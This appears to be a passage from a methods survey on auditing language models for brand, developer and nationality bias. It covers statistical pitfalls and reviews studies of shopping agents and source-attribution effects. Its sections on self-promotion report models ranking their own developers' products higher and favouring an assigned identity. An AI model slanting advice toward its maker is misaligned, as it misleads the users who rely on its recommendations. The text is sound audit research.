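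Short verdicts vary less between runs than long texts do. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024), models rarely wrote the same response ten times in a row, but the answer extracted from the response was often more stable. Faghih and colleagues found that repeated runs at a temperature of zero differed in correctness in 0.2 to 4.9 percent of cases. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* showed that models that reason at length before answering are more prone to this variation, because a rounding difference in an early token can change all the reasoning that follows. Vohra and Ravikiran, who ran their audit at a temperature of zero, acknowledge that their error bounds leave out variation between runs.

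A thousand identical answers to one prompt amount to a single observation, so perfect repeatability would not make an audit more informative. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. In Miller's example, the probability of a "yes" is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across items. At a temperature of 1, the variance between items is 1/12, and a single draw per item adds sampling variance of 1/6, for a total of 1/4. At a temperature of zero, every probability above one half becomes 1 and every other becomes 0. The sampling variance disappears, but the variance between items rises to 1/4, so the total is the same and repeated draws can no longer reduce any of it.

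### When can token probabilities replace sampling?

Reading $p$ directly from the token probabilities, as Tamkin and colleagues did, removes the need for thousands of draws to measure a small gap on a single input, but it does not reduce variation between templates. In the earlier example, it would lower the standard error from 1.7 to 1.4 points with fifty templates, but only from 4.6 to 4.5 points with five.

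Reading the probability of "yes" directly from the model fails when the model reasons before it answers, and Miller recommends this method only for tests without such reasoning. The reasoning may already have determined the answer, so the probability of "yes" may be 0.99 after one chain of reasoning and 0.02 after another. The auditor needs the average over many chains, which again requires sampling.

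First-token probabilities can also mislead when the model often starts with something other than the verdict. Suppose the first token is "Yes" with probability 0.2, "No" with 0.1 and "I" with 0.7. An auditor who looks only at "Yes" and "No" will conclude that the model favours "yes" two to one. But if nearly all the answers that start with "I" continue "I would not recommend it", the model usually says no. A brand name that makes the model more likely to start with "I" would also distort the measured gap. Auditors can check for this by adding up the probabilities of the verdict tokens, to see how much is missing, and by comparing the first-token result with a sample of full answers.

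Even when read correctly, a model's probabilities shift slightly on a shared server because of rounding. Fu and colleagues found shifts of similar size in all four models they tested, so a single reading is weak evidence for a very small gap between paired answers.

### Many comparisons

When there is no gap, a test at the 5 percent level gives a false alarm one time in twenty. Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 comparisons across groups, domains and question formats. If 36 such tests were independent and no gap existed anywhere, the chance of at least one false alarm would be $1 - 0.95^{36}$, or 84 percent. Brand audits can easily involve more comparisons. Twenty brands form 190 pairs, so testing every pair on a model with no preferences would produce nine or ten false alarms on average.

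The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, limits the chance of any false alarm by dividing the 5 percent threshold by the number of tests. With 36 tests, each p-value must be below 0.0014, and detecting a 5-point gap with 80 percent power takes about 3,260 draws per cue instead of 1,570. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which Vohra and Ravikiran used, is more lenient. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than its rank times 0.05/36, and reports that result and all those before it. The procedure is designed to keep the expected share of false alarms among the reported gaps below 5 percent.

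Neither correction helps if the auditor leaves out some of the comparisons. Someone who tries ten prompts and publishes only the one with the largest gap has still run ten tests. Messing cites a re-evaluation of research in which language models labelled the data. It found that a dishonest researcher could have reversed the direction of 68 percent of the statistically significant effects by choosing a model and prompt that gave the desired result.

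### Showing that a gap is small

An audit that finds no significant gap may have been too small to detect one. To show that any gap is negligible, the auditor needs an equivalence test, which checks whether the gap is smaller than a margin fixed in advance. In the usual version, the auditor calculates a 90 percent confidence interval for the gap and sees whether all of it lies inside the margin. This amounts to two tests at the 5 percent level, one against a gap above the upper limit and one against a gap below the lower limit.

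Suppose the margin is 3 points either way and the measured gap is 0.8 points. With a standard error of 1.0, the interval runs from −0.8 to 2.4, and the auditor can conclude that the gap is below 3 points. With a standard error of 4.6, it runs from −6.8 to 8.4, so the audit has neither found a gap nor ruled one out. A gap can also be real but negligible. An estimate of 2.0 points with a standard error of 0.5 differs significantly from zero but still falls inside the margin.

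Ruling out a gap takes about as much data as finding one. If a model has no gap on an input where $p = 0.5$, an auditor needs about 1,710 draws per cue for an 80 percent chance of confirming equivalence within a margin of 5 points. Choosing the margin means judging what size of gap would matter, and an auditor who chose it after seeing the results could make almost any audit pass. Vohra and Ravikiran based their margin on the disparities in an earlier study. They could exclude a ranking penalty of that size in hiring but not in lending or medical triage.

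A planted disparity tests the analysis instead of the model. The auditor adds a gap of known size to the data, for example by raising one group's scores by a fixed amount, and checks whether the analysis recovers it. A mislabelled column or a faulty treatment of ties would distort the gap or hide it. Vohra and Ravikiran planted disparities of several sizes in their triage rankings. They estimated a planted gap of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.10 as 0.08, but the interval for the smaller gap included zero, so the analysis could not reliably detect gaps that small. If the auditor plants the gap after the model has answered, the check can't show whether the model noticed the cue.

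## What have audits of brand preference found?

Language models choose familiar brands very consistently when the products are otherwise identical, but a slightly better rating or a lower price for a competing product often changes their choice. *Incumbent Advantage* (Chu and Hou, 2026) found both effects in one set of experiments. Other audits ask open questions and find that models repeatedly name the same few brands, many of them American. Those results are harder to interpret because the brands' products differ.

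### Ten products with the same specifications

Chu and Hou asked three models to recommend one skincare product from a list of ten, one with a real brand name and nine with invented names. All ten had the same price, active ingredients, rating (4.5 stars) and number of reviews (5,000), so a model that ignored names would have recommended the real brand about 10 percent of the time. GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash recommended the real brand in all 670 valid trials, which covered four kinds of skincare product and prompts in English and Chinese. When Chu and Hou repeated the test with charging cables and batteries, the real brands (Anker and Duracell) were recommended in all 213 valid trials.

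Each product had its own brief, neutral description, so the content was not perfectly matched. Differences in wording are unlikely to explain such a uniform result, but swapping the descriptions between brands would have ruled them out. The 670 trials involved only three real brands (CeraVe, Paula's Choice and EltaMD), and the models may treat others differently. The models are also no longer the newest (GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024).

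Chu and Hou then offered the models two products at a time, one real and one invented, and made the invented one gradually better. With equal specifications, the invented brand won 6.0 percent of the time. With a rating 0.1 stars higher, the smallest advantage they tried, it won 64.3 percent. They estimated where it would win half the time by drawing a straight line between the two results:

$$0.1 \times \frac{50 - 6.0}{64.3 - 6.0} \approx 0.075 \text{ stars}$$

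By the same method, a price cut of 7.3 percent or 1.6 times as many reviews would also be enough.

The 0.075-star figure averages results from models that behaved very differently. When the invented brand had a 0.1-star advantage, GPT-4o-mini chose it 92 percent of the time and Gemini 83 percent, but Claude only 22 percent. Claude's rate levelled off at 42.5 percent as the advantage grew, so a higher rating alone never led it to choose the invented brand even half the time.

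Chu and Hou also report that brand explained only 1.2 percent of the variation in how the models ranked products, against 82.4 percent for specifications such as rating, price and reviews. These shares depend on how far apart the researchers set the specifications. Products with high specifications came first and products with low ones came last or nearly last, whatever their names, and including these easy cases makes brand's share small. At medium specifications, the average rank was 1.5 for a real brand and 5.6 for an invented one. For someone choosing between similar products, that difference is more relevant than the 1.2 percent.

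### Real or merely familiar?

The real brand was the only familiar name in each of these lists, because Chu and Hou discarded any invented name that had more than 100 Google results or that led a model to recall a specific product. The real brand could have won because the models favour CeraVe in particular, because they favour any name they recognize, or because they avoid names they don't.

Chu and Hou reject distrust as an explanation. They argue that a model that distrusted unknown names would need a large rating advantage before choosing one, whereas an advantage of 0.1 stars was usually enough. This rules out strong distrust but not mild distrust. They also point out that some incumbents were harder to beat than others. With a 0.1-star advantage, invented brands won 67 percent of comparisons with Duracell batteries but only 43 percent with Anker cables. A uniform penalty on unknown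 names would not produce this difference, though batteries and cables may differ in other ways.

Their results also suggest that a model may pick a brand from a list even if it would rarely name that brand unprompted. When they asked the models in Chinese for their five best sunscreen brands, EltaMD appeared in at most 20 percent of the lists, yet it won every trial against invented names, including those in Chinese. To separate familiarity from a preference for one company, an auditor would need to put the same specifications under several equally famous names.

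The brand name also lost most of its influence when a rival's description contained a claim of quality. When Chu and Hou kept the specifications equal but added a made-up clinical trial to the invented brand's description, the invented brand won 73 percent of head-to-head comparisons. In lists of ten, one rival with such a claim reduced the real brand's share of recommendations from 100 percent to 19.8 percent, but the share recovered to 93.8 percent when all nine rivals had a claim. This pattern fits their view that the models use the name as a tiebreaker when nothing else distinguishes the products.

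In some shopping systems, a brand's name may not be able to break a tie because a search filters out the product before the model sees it. Chu and Hou built a small system that first searched the product descriptions for those most similar to the user's request. The search ranked the real brand 8.5th out of ten on average. When the model received only the top five descriptions and no rival made a clinical claim, the real brand was never among the five, so its share of recommendations fell to zero.

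### Open questions and American brands

People often ask an assistant for a good hotel or running shoe without listing options to choose from. Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*, studied such requests with a method called ChoiceEval. They defined nine types of user, such as budget-conscious shoppers and people who care most about the environment. For each type, GPT-4o wrote 23 questions on each of ten topics, for a total of 2,070. In March 2025, the researchers asked GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 every question in English from Sweden, using a fresh chat each time. GPT-4o then extracted the top five recommendations from each answer.

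The models kept naming the same brands. All three put Tesla in the top five for about nine in ten questions on electric cars. Samsung appeared in 91 to 100 percent of the answers on smartphones, and Marriott in 42.5 to 77.2 percent of those on hotels. Averaged over the ten topics, each model included its most frequent choice in 70 to 76 percent of its answers.

To compare regions, Rienecker and colleagues counted the recommendations that went to each one and took the logarithm of the ratio:

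$$\text{log ratio} = \ln\frac{n_{\text{US}} + 0.5}{n_{\text{Europe}} + 0.5}$$

The 0.5 prevents division by zero. For GPT-4o, the average log ratio for running shoes was 1.48, so American brands appeared about 4.4 times as often as European ones. GPT-4o and Gemini favoured the United States over Europe in all eight topics analysed this way, and over Asia in most. DeepSeek also favoured American brands, usually less strongly. However, it recommended European cities for weekend trips about 2.7 times as often as American ones.

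The largest ratios partly reflect the choice to add 0.5 to each count. GPT-4o's average log ratio for laptops was 4.96, or about 143 American recommendations for every European one. A user group with 71 American recommendations and no European ones would produce almost the same ratio, but adding 1 instead of 0.5 would reduce it to 72. Rienecker and colleagues also write that the ratios for Gemini and GPT-4o approached or exceeded seven to one in every comparison, but their tables include many smaller ratios. For example, GPT-4o's log ratio for electric cars against Europe was 1.12, or about three to one.

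None of this content was matched. Like Malthouse and colleagues' lists of drills, the answers reflect everything the models have learned about real companies, including the quality of their products. The statistical test treats a log ratio of zero as the absence of bias, which is right only if an unbiased model would recommend equal numbers of American and European products. If few European companies make laptops, a well-informed assistant will seldom recommend a European laptop, even if it has no bias.

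Rienecker and colleagues offer three further kinds of evidence: stable answers, agreement across types of user, and comparisons with market data.

They ran the questions five times and found nearly the same ranking of laptop brands each time, with rank correlations of at least 0.95. The audit is therefore repeatable, but it would be just as repeatable if the model recommended laptops purely on merit. Like the reliability coefficient in Żatuchin's data, these correlations can be high simply because some brands are far more popular than others. They also found no significant difference between the five runs (p = 0.99), but did not test for equivalence.

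For each topic, the researchers calculated a log ratio for each of the nine user groups and tested whether the average differed from zero. This allows for clustering within groups. However, the researchers chose the groups themselves rather than sampling users at random, and each group counts equally even if few real users resemble it. The average can also hide groups that lean the other way, so the researchers would have to report all nine ratios to show that the pattern holds for every group.

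American options dominate the models' answers more than they dominate some of the markets. The top ten in the university rankings the researchers used contained five European institutions, four American ones and one Asian one, while the models' top tens were mostly American. This is probably the most informative comparison, since the rankings are at least meant to measure quality. For weekend trips, Gemini's ten most recommended cities were all American, whereas the ten cities with the most international visitors are all in Asia or Europe. But people take weekend trips close to home, so international arrivals are a poor standard. For running shoes, the researchers cite a ranking of footwear companies by revenue, which includes companies that sell other kinds of shoe. BYD sells more electric cars than any other company, but it may not sell them where the user lives.

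Chu and Hou's experiment suggests one reason open questions produce such concentrated answers. A question about running shoes contains no prices or ratings, so the model has to rely on what it learned about the brands in training. If familiarity breaks ties between identical products, it may matter more when the model has no specifications to compare. Neither study tests this directly, because ChoiceEval doesn't vary the amount of information in the question.

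### Does a model favour brands from its own country?

A model may favour brands from the country where its developer is based, or brands from the country where the user lives. The ChoiceEval results only partly support the idea that models favour their developers' countries. The two American models favoured American brands most strongly overall, but DeepSeek, a Chinese model, also recommended American running shoes, hotels and telephone companies far more often than Asian ones. For running shoes, it favoured American over Asian brands more strongly than either American model did.

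*Cultural Encoding in Large Language Models* (Huang, Situ and Ye, 2026) compared three Chinese models (Qwen3, DeepSeek and Doubao) with three international ones (GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini). The study asked about 30 brands of workplace software, such as Slack and DingTalk, and recorded whether each answer mentioned the brand. Across 1,909 answers to questions in English, the Chinese models mentioned the brand 88.9 percent of the time and the international models 58.3 percent.

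| Origin of brand | International models | Chinese models |
|---|---|---|
| Western | 72.1% | 81.3% |
| Chinese | 31.2% | 96.8% |
| Global or mixed | 71.6% | 88.6% |

The Chinese models mentioned every type of brand more often than the international models did, so the overall difference of 30.6 points does not measure home preference. Comparing brands within each group of models is more informative, and it shows that both groups leaned toward brands from their own side. International models mentioned Western brands 41 points more often than Chinese brands, and Chinese models mentioned Chinese brands 15.5 points more often than Western brands.

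There are several reasons to treat these numbers cautiously. The products were not matched, and some questions already named the brand. Huang and colleagues report that international models mentioned the Chinese platform Zhizibianjie 0 percent of the time, but they also quote an answer in which GPT-4o names the platform to say that it has no information about it, so it is unclear what they counted as a mention. They removed 891 answers, mostly about Chinese brands, because the questions contained Chinese characters. They attribute the difference to training data, but one of the international models could search the web, and the two groups of models differ in many other ways. They work for a consultancy that shares its name with Zhizibianjie, their main example, although they deny any commercial relationship with the platform. They also date their data collection to November and December 2026,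 which can't be right because the paper came out in January 2026.

Kamruzzaman, Nguyen and Kim (2024) varied the user's country in an earlier experiment, reported in *Global is Good, Local is Bad?*. They told GPT-4o and three small open models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B) that the user came from a particular country and could buy either a global or a local brand at the same price. Across 193 countries and four types of product, GPT-4o chose the local brand 75 percent of the time, Mistral 76 percent, Llama 85 percent and Gemma only 23 percent. Choices varied widely by product. GPT-4o recommended the local brand in every case for drinks, but the global brand in 98 percent of cases for electronics.

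In another of their experiments, the models filled in blanks in sentences about brands, and all four associated positive words more with global brands than with local ones. The prompts labelled each brand, for example as "a global brand". When the researchers removed the brand names and left only the labels, the association usually became stronger, so the result seems to depend more on the words "global" and "local" than on names like Nike. Together, the two experiments also show that a model can associate global brands with better qualities and still recommend a local one.

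Neither Huang and colleagues nor Rienecker and colleagues attached different countries to the same product. Kamruzzaman and colleagues held the cost equal but compared two unnamed brands and gave the model no other information about them. A matched test of home preference would describe one product in full and change only where its maker is based.

### Shopping agents

Some AI assistants now choose and buy products for users. To study them, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* They showed each agent eight real Amazon listings in two rows of four and asked it to buy one. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the product categories included fitness watches, staplers and toothpaste. For each category, the researchers made 500 versions of the page, randomly varying each product's position, price, rating,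 number of reviews and tags, such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick".

They then estimated a score for each product, which determines its probability of being chosen in the same way as a token's score does at a temperature of 1. The score is the sum of the effects of position, tags, price, rating and reviews, plus a constant $\theta_j$ for product $j$. For a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10 percent of the time, an extra 0.1 stars raised the probability to between 15 and 20 percent, depending on the model. An "Overall Pick" tag raised it to between 20 and 43 percent, and a "Sponsored" tag lowered it to between 8 and 9 percent. Claude would choose a product 4.5 percent of the time in the bottom right corner, but about five times as often in either of the two middle places of the top row.

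Because the researchers assigned these features at random, the experiment shows that the features caused the changes. It does not show what effect brand names had, because each name always stayed with its own product. The constant $\theta_j$ combines the effect of the name with that of the picture, the title and everything else about the listing. Claude bought a Fitbit Inspire in 45 percent of trials, while the other two language models bought it in about 25 percent. This shows that the models chose watches differently, but not that they responded differently to the name Fitbit. The agents also never bought the Amazon Basics stapler, for reasons that may have nothing to do with its brand. Shuffling the brand names among the listings would have isolated their effect.

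The experiment nevertheless helps to explain Claude's behaviour in Chu and Hou's tests. Allouah and colleagues gave agents listings that were identical except that one had a rating 0.1 stars higher. Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose the better-rated listing 28.7 percent of the time. Claude's reluctance to switch to an invented brand rated 0.1 stars higher may therefore be partly a failure to act on small rating differences, and only partly a preference for the familiar brand. The comparison is rough, because the two studies used different versions of Claude and different displays.

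*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested agents built on 17 models. Each agent compared two real products from the same category and had to put one in the cart. Each set of experiments used 50 pairs. In one set, the products had similar ratings and prices. Another used pairs selected for equal ratings, and a third used those same pairs with the prices made equal as well.

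As the researchers removed differences between the products, the agents relied more on those that remained. When ratings were similar but unequal, being the cheaper product raised the probability that the agent on Llama 4 Maverick would choose it by 30 percentage points. The effect rose to 93 points when ratings were equal. Once prices were equal too, most agents responded to the order in which they had viewed the products, usually favouring the second. Adding phrases such as "This product is a best seller!" also had large effects, averaging 62 points for GPT-4o across the phrases tested. Thirty people given the pairs from the first set responded much less, with effects of 5 points for a higher rating and 9 points for a lower price, neither statistically significant.

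Cherep and colleagues did not swap brand names either, but their results make Chu and Hou's 670 wins less surprising. When an agent must choose among options that differ in only one way, that difference can decide nearly every choice, even if it would have little effect in a normal comparison. A unanimous result in a perfectly matched list may therefore be a poor measure of how strongly the model prefers the brand.

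Preferences can also change with a software update. When Google replaced the preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, Allouah and colleagues found that the agent's purchases shifted substantially between products and it began to favour the top row instead of the bottom one. Results for a named model may therefore apply only to the version the auditor tested.

### Do models favour their own developers?

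Dubash and Friedler (2026), in *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to rank competing AI systems for tasks such as coding and mathematics, then compared the rankings with the systems' benchmark performance. On average, the models ranked their own company's products 0.2 positions higher than the benchmarks justified. The effect was largest for OpenAI's models.

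Instead of matching content, this design adjusts for quality afterwards, using benchmarks that may leave out things users care about, such as cost or ease of use. If a company's models were better in those respects, an impartial adviser would also rank them above their benchmark position. A bias shared by all three providers is harder to explain this way, because they can't all be better than one another.

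*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) varied which company counted as a model's own while keeping the brands the same. The first test was a word-association task in which a model received a list of good words, such as "peace", and bad words, such as "war", and had to write one of two names after each. When used through their public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 paired their own names with the good words and a rival's name with the bad ones 87 to 98 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no preference.

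When the researchers repeated the task through OpenAI's API, GPT-4o's preference disappeared. It favoured its own name in 51 percent of answers when the rival was Claude and 53 percent when the rival was Gemini. Lehr and colleagues suspected that the website's hidden instructions identified the model as ChatGPT and that the API version lacked this information. When they added one line to the instructions stating the model's true identity, the figures rose to 91 and 94 percent.

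The researchers then used the models' instructions to give them a false identity. When told that it was Gemini or Claude, GPT-4o favoured the name GPT over that rival less than 1 percent of the time. Gemini 2.0 Flash also reversed its preference when told that it was Claude, but was roughly neutral between the two names when told that it was ChatGPT. The effect extended to the companies behind the models. GPT-4o favoured OpenAI over Google in 98 percent of answers under its true identity, but in only 10 percent when told that it was Gemini.

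The false identity rules out several explanations that complicate other brand audits. OpenAI's reputation and product quality are the same in both conditions, so neither can explain the reversal. The appearance of a name in the instructions cannot explain it alone either, because "You are not ChatGPT" did not produce the same preference for ChatGPT. The models may still have been playing the role the instructions gave them. Lehr and colleagues tested this by also telling the models to be neutral, which barely changed the results. That is some evidence against role-playing, but a model could still treat loyalty to a company as part of the role.

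The effects were much smaller in realistic decisions. Lehr and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to rate job applicants, security software and a medical chatbot on seven-point scales. The paired descriptions differed in which AI model the applicant had praised or the software used. In 20 of 24 comparisons, the models gave significantly higher ratings to the option linked to the identity they had been assigned, but often by less than a quarter of a point. The researchers describe many of these effects as statistically large because repeated ratings varied very little. A small shift could still decide between two closely matched applicants, though it would rarely get a weak applicant chosen.

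The design can separate loyalty to an assigned identity from a general brand preference, as the medical chatbot example shows. When told that it was ChatGPT, GPT-4o rated the chatbot's safety 0.15 points higher when the chatbot ran on GPT rather than Gemini. When told that it was Gemini, it rated the Gemini version 0.55 points higher. If only identity mattered, these two differences should be about equal. The gap between the ratings (GPT minus Gemini) was +0.15 under the first identity and −0.55 under the second. The average gap was −0.20, so GPT-4o slightly favored the Gemini version overall, and the assigned identity moved the gap 0.35 points in either direction from that average.

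GPT-4o would have passed an audit that gave it no instructions about its identity, but the version on the public website would have failed. Auditors who test developer preference through an API therefore need to report what the instructions said about the model's identity.

Swapping the labels on finished work is another way to keep content fixed. In *Structured but Fragile*, Malacaria and Zhang (2026) had four models write plans for defending computer networks, then had models from the same four companies grade them. The plans were anonymous in the main experiment, so names can't explain why Gemini and Grok graded their own plans slightly higher than other models did. Gemini and Grok may recognize their own work, or they may apply the same standards when writing plans and grading them.

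In another experiment, Malacaria and Zhang put the names back but rotated them, so that ChatGPT's plan carried Claude's name, Claude's plan carried Gemini's, and so on. Each grader then saw its own name on a plan that another model had written. If it grades that plan higher than the anonymous version, the name is responsible. Malacaria and Zhang describe the self-preference in their study as moderate, but a label unrelated to any developer could also have a large effect. When they labelled a deliberately poor plan "optimal", its grades improved dramatically.

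## What have audits of nationality preference found?

Language models tend to agree less with a statement when the prompt says that "a person from China" wrote it, and the drop is largest in a Chinese model, DeepSeek. The effect depends heavily on the topic, and on health care, statements attributed to Americans get lower ratings. When the cue is instead the language of the question, models refer more to the people and laws of a country where that language is spoken.

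### One statement, ten possible authors

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models*, tested four models: OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and a large model from the French company Mistral. They prompted each model for its own position on 24 contested topics, such as vaccination mandates and the war in Ukraine, and collected 50 statements per model on each topic, or 4,800 in total. All four models then rated their agreement with every statement from 0 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement) and gave a short explanation.

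The researchers repeated the rating under ten conditions. In one, they named no source. In four, they attributed the text to "a person", "a person from the US", "a person from France" or "a person from China". In the other five, they attributed it to a language model, either unnamed or named with its country, as in "Deepseek Reasoner, a LLM from China". Each model rated each statement once per condition, for 192,000 ratings in total. The text was identical across conditions, so these are matched pairs in the strict sense.

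When the prompt named no source, average ratings were above 90 percent for every combination of rater and writer. Germani and Spitale take this as evidence that the models do not hold sharply opposed ideologies. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the models were rating positions that they or similar models had recommended. Rating statements written by people who disagree with one another would be a harder test.

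The preprint, *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025), gives the results by model and topic. Compared with the prompt that named no source, "a person from China" lowered DeepSeek's average rating by 6.2 percentage points, the largest fall of the four. On the three topics in international politics (Taiwan, Ukraine and Gaza), the falls were much larger:

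| Model | Change in rating, international politics |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek Reasoner | −24.4 points |
| Grok 2 | −14.2 points |
| Mistral | −4.5 points (not significant) |
| o3-mini | −2.6 points |

Within this group, DeepSeek's ratings fell by 23.2 points on Ukraine and rose by 1.2 points on Gaza. Each topic had the same number of statements, so the group's average change of −24.4 points implies a fall of about 51 points on Taiwan's sovereignty, from roughly 79 percent to 28 percent. The three topics make up an eighth of the data but account for half of DeepSeek's overall fall. On the other 21 topics, ratings fell by about 3.6 points on average. *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, a University of Zurich article about the study, mentions a fall of "up to 75 percent" on topics such as Taiwan, without specifying whether this means percentage points or a share of the original rating.

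Mistral's fall of 4.5 points was not significant, although o3-mini's smaller fall of 2.6 points was. The researchers mostly used a test that compares the ranks of the ratings instead of their averages, and a few of Mistral's ratings may have dropped a long way while most hardly moved. The test also treats the two versions of a statement as unrelated, so it loses the precision that pairing provides.

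The choice of comparison also matters a little, because mentioning any human author shifted the ratings, up by 0.7 points in o3-mini and slightly down in the other three models. Comparing "a person from China" with "a person" isolates nationality better, since both prompts mention an author. Germani and Spitale report that ratings for Chinese authors were also lower on this comparison, and lower than for French or American authors.

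### The Taiwan example

In one statement, Grok 2 argued that the world should recognize Taiwan as a sovereign, independent state on the grounds of democracy and self-determination. When the prompt attributed the statement to "a person", DeepSeek rated its agreement at 85 percent. It called the argument coherent but added that it "overlooks One-China policy complexities". When the prompt attributed the same text to "a person from China", DeepSeek rated its agreement at 0 percent. In its explanation, it no longer discussed the quality of the argument and rejected the statement for not aligning with the One-China Principle, Beijing's position that Taiwan is part of China. In its reasoning, DeepSeek wrote that a Chinese person would be expected to follow that principle and so should not support Taiwanese independence.

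Other pairs show the same kind of reversal, and one of them involves an American author:

| Model | Position in the statement | Rating, "a person" | Rating, nationality given |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Taiwan is independent | 85% | 0% (China) |
| DeepSeek | Ukraine is right and Russia is wrong | 95% | 15% (China) |
| DeepSeek | The media should be free of state control | 95% | 20% (China) |
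| Grok 2 | Health care should be universal and publicly funded | 95% | 0% (US) |

In each case, the model's explanation described a conflict between the statement and the author's country. DeepSeek's explanation referred to China's neutral stance on the war and its state-controlled media, and Grok 2's referred to the structure of the American health system.

The researchers picked these examples to illustrate the effect, and each rating comes from a single response. The averages over hundreds of statements are better evidence that the fall is real, and the examples are mainly useful for the models' explanations. The explanations also need some caution, because the prompt asked for the rating first. Grok 2 does not reason before it answers, so it had already produced its 0 when it began to explain. DeepSeek does reason first, so its explanation of the Taiwan rating is somewhat more informative.

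Germani and Spitale describe another Taiwan comparison that is less well matched because it used two different statements, both written by Grok 2 and making similar arguments. DeepSeek rated one at 50 percent when the prompt named no source, and the other at 0 percent when the prompt said that DeepSeek had written it. Some of the difference could therefore come from the statements' wording.

### Dislike of the author, or an expectation about the author?

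Whether the models marked down Chinese authors depended on the topic. Germani and Spitale found no visible effect on environmental topics. On Gaza, DeepSeek and Mistral agreed slightly more with statements when the author was Chinese and gave lower ratings to American authors (by 1.5 and 1.8 points). Among the information topics, DeepSeek's ratings of Chinese authors fell sharply for media freedom but not significantly for health misinformation or the regulation of social media.

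Germani and Spitale therefore suggest that the models expect people to share their government's position and rate a statement lower when it departs from that position. They call this a procedural shortcut rather than explicit xenophobia. They also consider that developers may have trained the models to repeat official views on sensitive subjects. Both explanations could be true, and the experiment can't separate them.

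The expectation account fits most of the results, including the low rating for an American who supports public health care. It also fits the especially large effect when DeepSeek rated Grok 2's statements on international politics. Among the statements on Taiwan, DeepSeek agreed least with Grok 2's when no source was given (56 percent, compared with 83 to 92 percent for the other writers), perhaps because Grok 2's supported independence most strongly.

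But the experiment can't test this account directly because it lacks statements on both sides of each question, such as one that supports Taiwanese independence and one that opposes it. If DeepSeek associates Chinese authors with Beijing's positions, attributing the statement against independence to a Chinese person should leave its rating unchanged or raise it. If DeepSeek is biased against Chinese authors whatever they write, the ratings of both statements should fall.

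The rating scale also makes decreases easier to detect than increases. When the average is above 90 percent, a cue can raise it by less than 10 points but lower it by more than 90. If "from China" raised the ratings of half the statements and lowered the ratings of the other half, the changes might cancel on a scale with room in both directions. Here the 100 percent limit would cap the increases, so the average would fall.

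Whatever the cause, a Chinese writer who defends press freedom gets a lower rating than an anonymous writer of the same text.

### Replacing nationalities with names

Real documents more often contain a name than a phrase like "a person from China". Pelosio, Batra and colleagues (2025), in *Obscured but Not Erased*, tested whether nationality stereotypes persist when a name replaces the nationality label. They started from the Bias Benchmark for QA, a set of multiple-choice questions about pairs of people. In one question, an estate agent is selling two homes, one for an Indian family and one for an Iraqi family, and the model must say which home is hard to sell because it smells. The text gives no clue, so the correct answer is "Unknown".

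For each of the 68 nationalities in the questions, the researchers collected ten first names, five male and five female. They then replaced the nationality labels with these names, so "the Indian family" became "Santhosh's family" and "the Iraqi family" became "Hussein's family". They selected names at random three times, producing 9,240 new prompts, and gave these to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

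The bias score for questions with no clue combines how often the model is wrong with how often its wrong answers match the stereotype. If $\alpha$ is the share of "Unknown" answers, $n$ is the number of answers that pick a person and $n_b$ is the number of those that match the stereotype, the score is

$$\beta = (1-\alpha)\,\frac{2n_b - n}{n}$$

Suppose a model answers "Unknown" to 80 of 100 questions, picks the stereotyped person in 14 and the other person in 6. Its score is $0.2 \times 8/20$, or 8 percent, which is the difference between 14 percent and 6 percent. On the version with names, Pelosio and colleagues report a score of 9 percent for Anthropic's smaller model, Claude Haiku, and 3.5 percent for the larger Claude Sonnet.

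Replacing labels with names reduced the errors but did not eliminate them. On questions with no clue, GPT-4o's error rate with names was 68 percent of its error rate with labels, and GPT-4o-mini's was 76 percent. Tamkin and colleagues likewise found that race had a smaller effect when names signalled it.

The smaller effect could mean that models apply stereotypes less readily to names, or that they often don't connect the name with the intended country. Pelosio and colleagues acknowledge that many names are used in more than one country and give the example of Mohammed, now one of the most commonly registered names in the United Kingdom. They chose the names using census reports, Wikipedia and similar sources, whereas Bertrand and Mullainathan asked people what race they associated with each name.

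The remaining errors do not all reflect nationality either. A model that tends to pick someone instead of answering "Unknown" would make errors about any two people. A control version with two names from the same country would show how many errors occur when nationality offers no basis for choosing. The bias score is more informative than the error rate because random guesses between the two people cancel out.

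### When there is a right answer

Unlike the ratings of political statements, the question about the two homes has a correct answer, "Unknown". A model can treat two nationalities identically and still be wrong, by choosing each of them half the time. The benchmark also has versions of each question that reveal who did what. In one, an Italian has spent three years in prison over a money-laundering scheme and an African has a few unpaid parking tickets. Naming the Italian as the one with links to organized crime is then correct, even though it matches a stereotype. A matched-pair comparison alone would show only that the model's answer depended on nationality.

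Questions about countries themselves need an outside standard even more, because countries differ. Suppose a model rates press freedom at 70 out of 100 in country $A$ and 40 in country $B$, while a published index gives them 80 and 60. Writing $m$ for the model's rating and $b$ for the benchmark, the part of the gap that the index does not account for is

$$(m_A - m_B) - (b_A - b_B) = 30 - 20 = 10 \text{ points}$$

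A comparison without the index would attribute all 30 points to the model. The model is also too harsh on both countries, but this general error favours neither.

Even the remaining 10 points may not be specific to these countries. A model that followed the rule $m = 1.5b - 50$ for every country would give exactly these ratings, exaggerating all differences by the same proportion. An auditor needs ratings of many countries to see whether a particular one is above or below the general trend. The result also depends on the index. If its compilers rate country $A$ too highly, an accurate model will appear biased against $A$.

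### Accents

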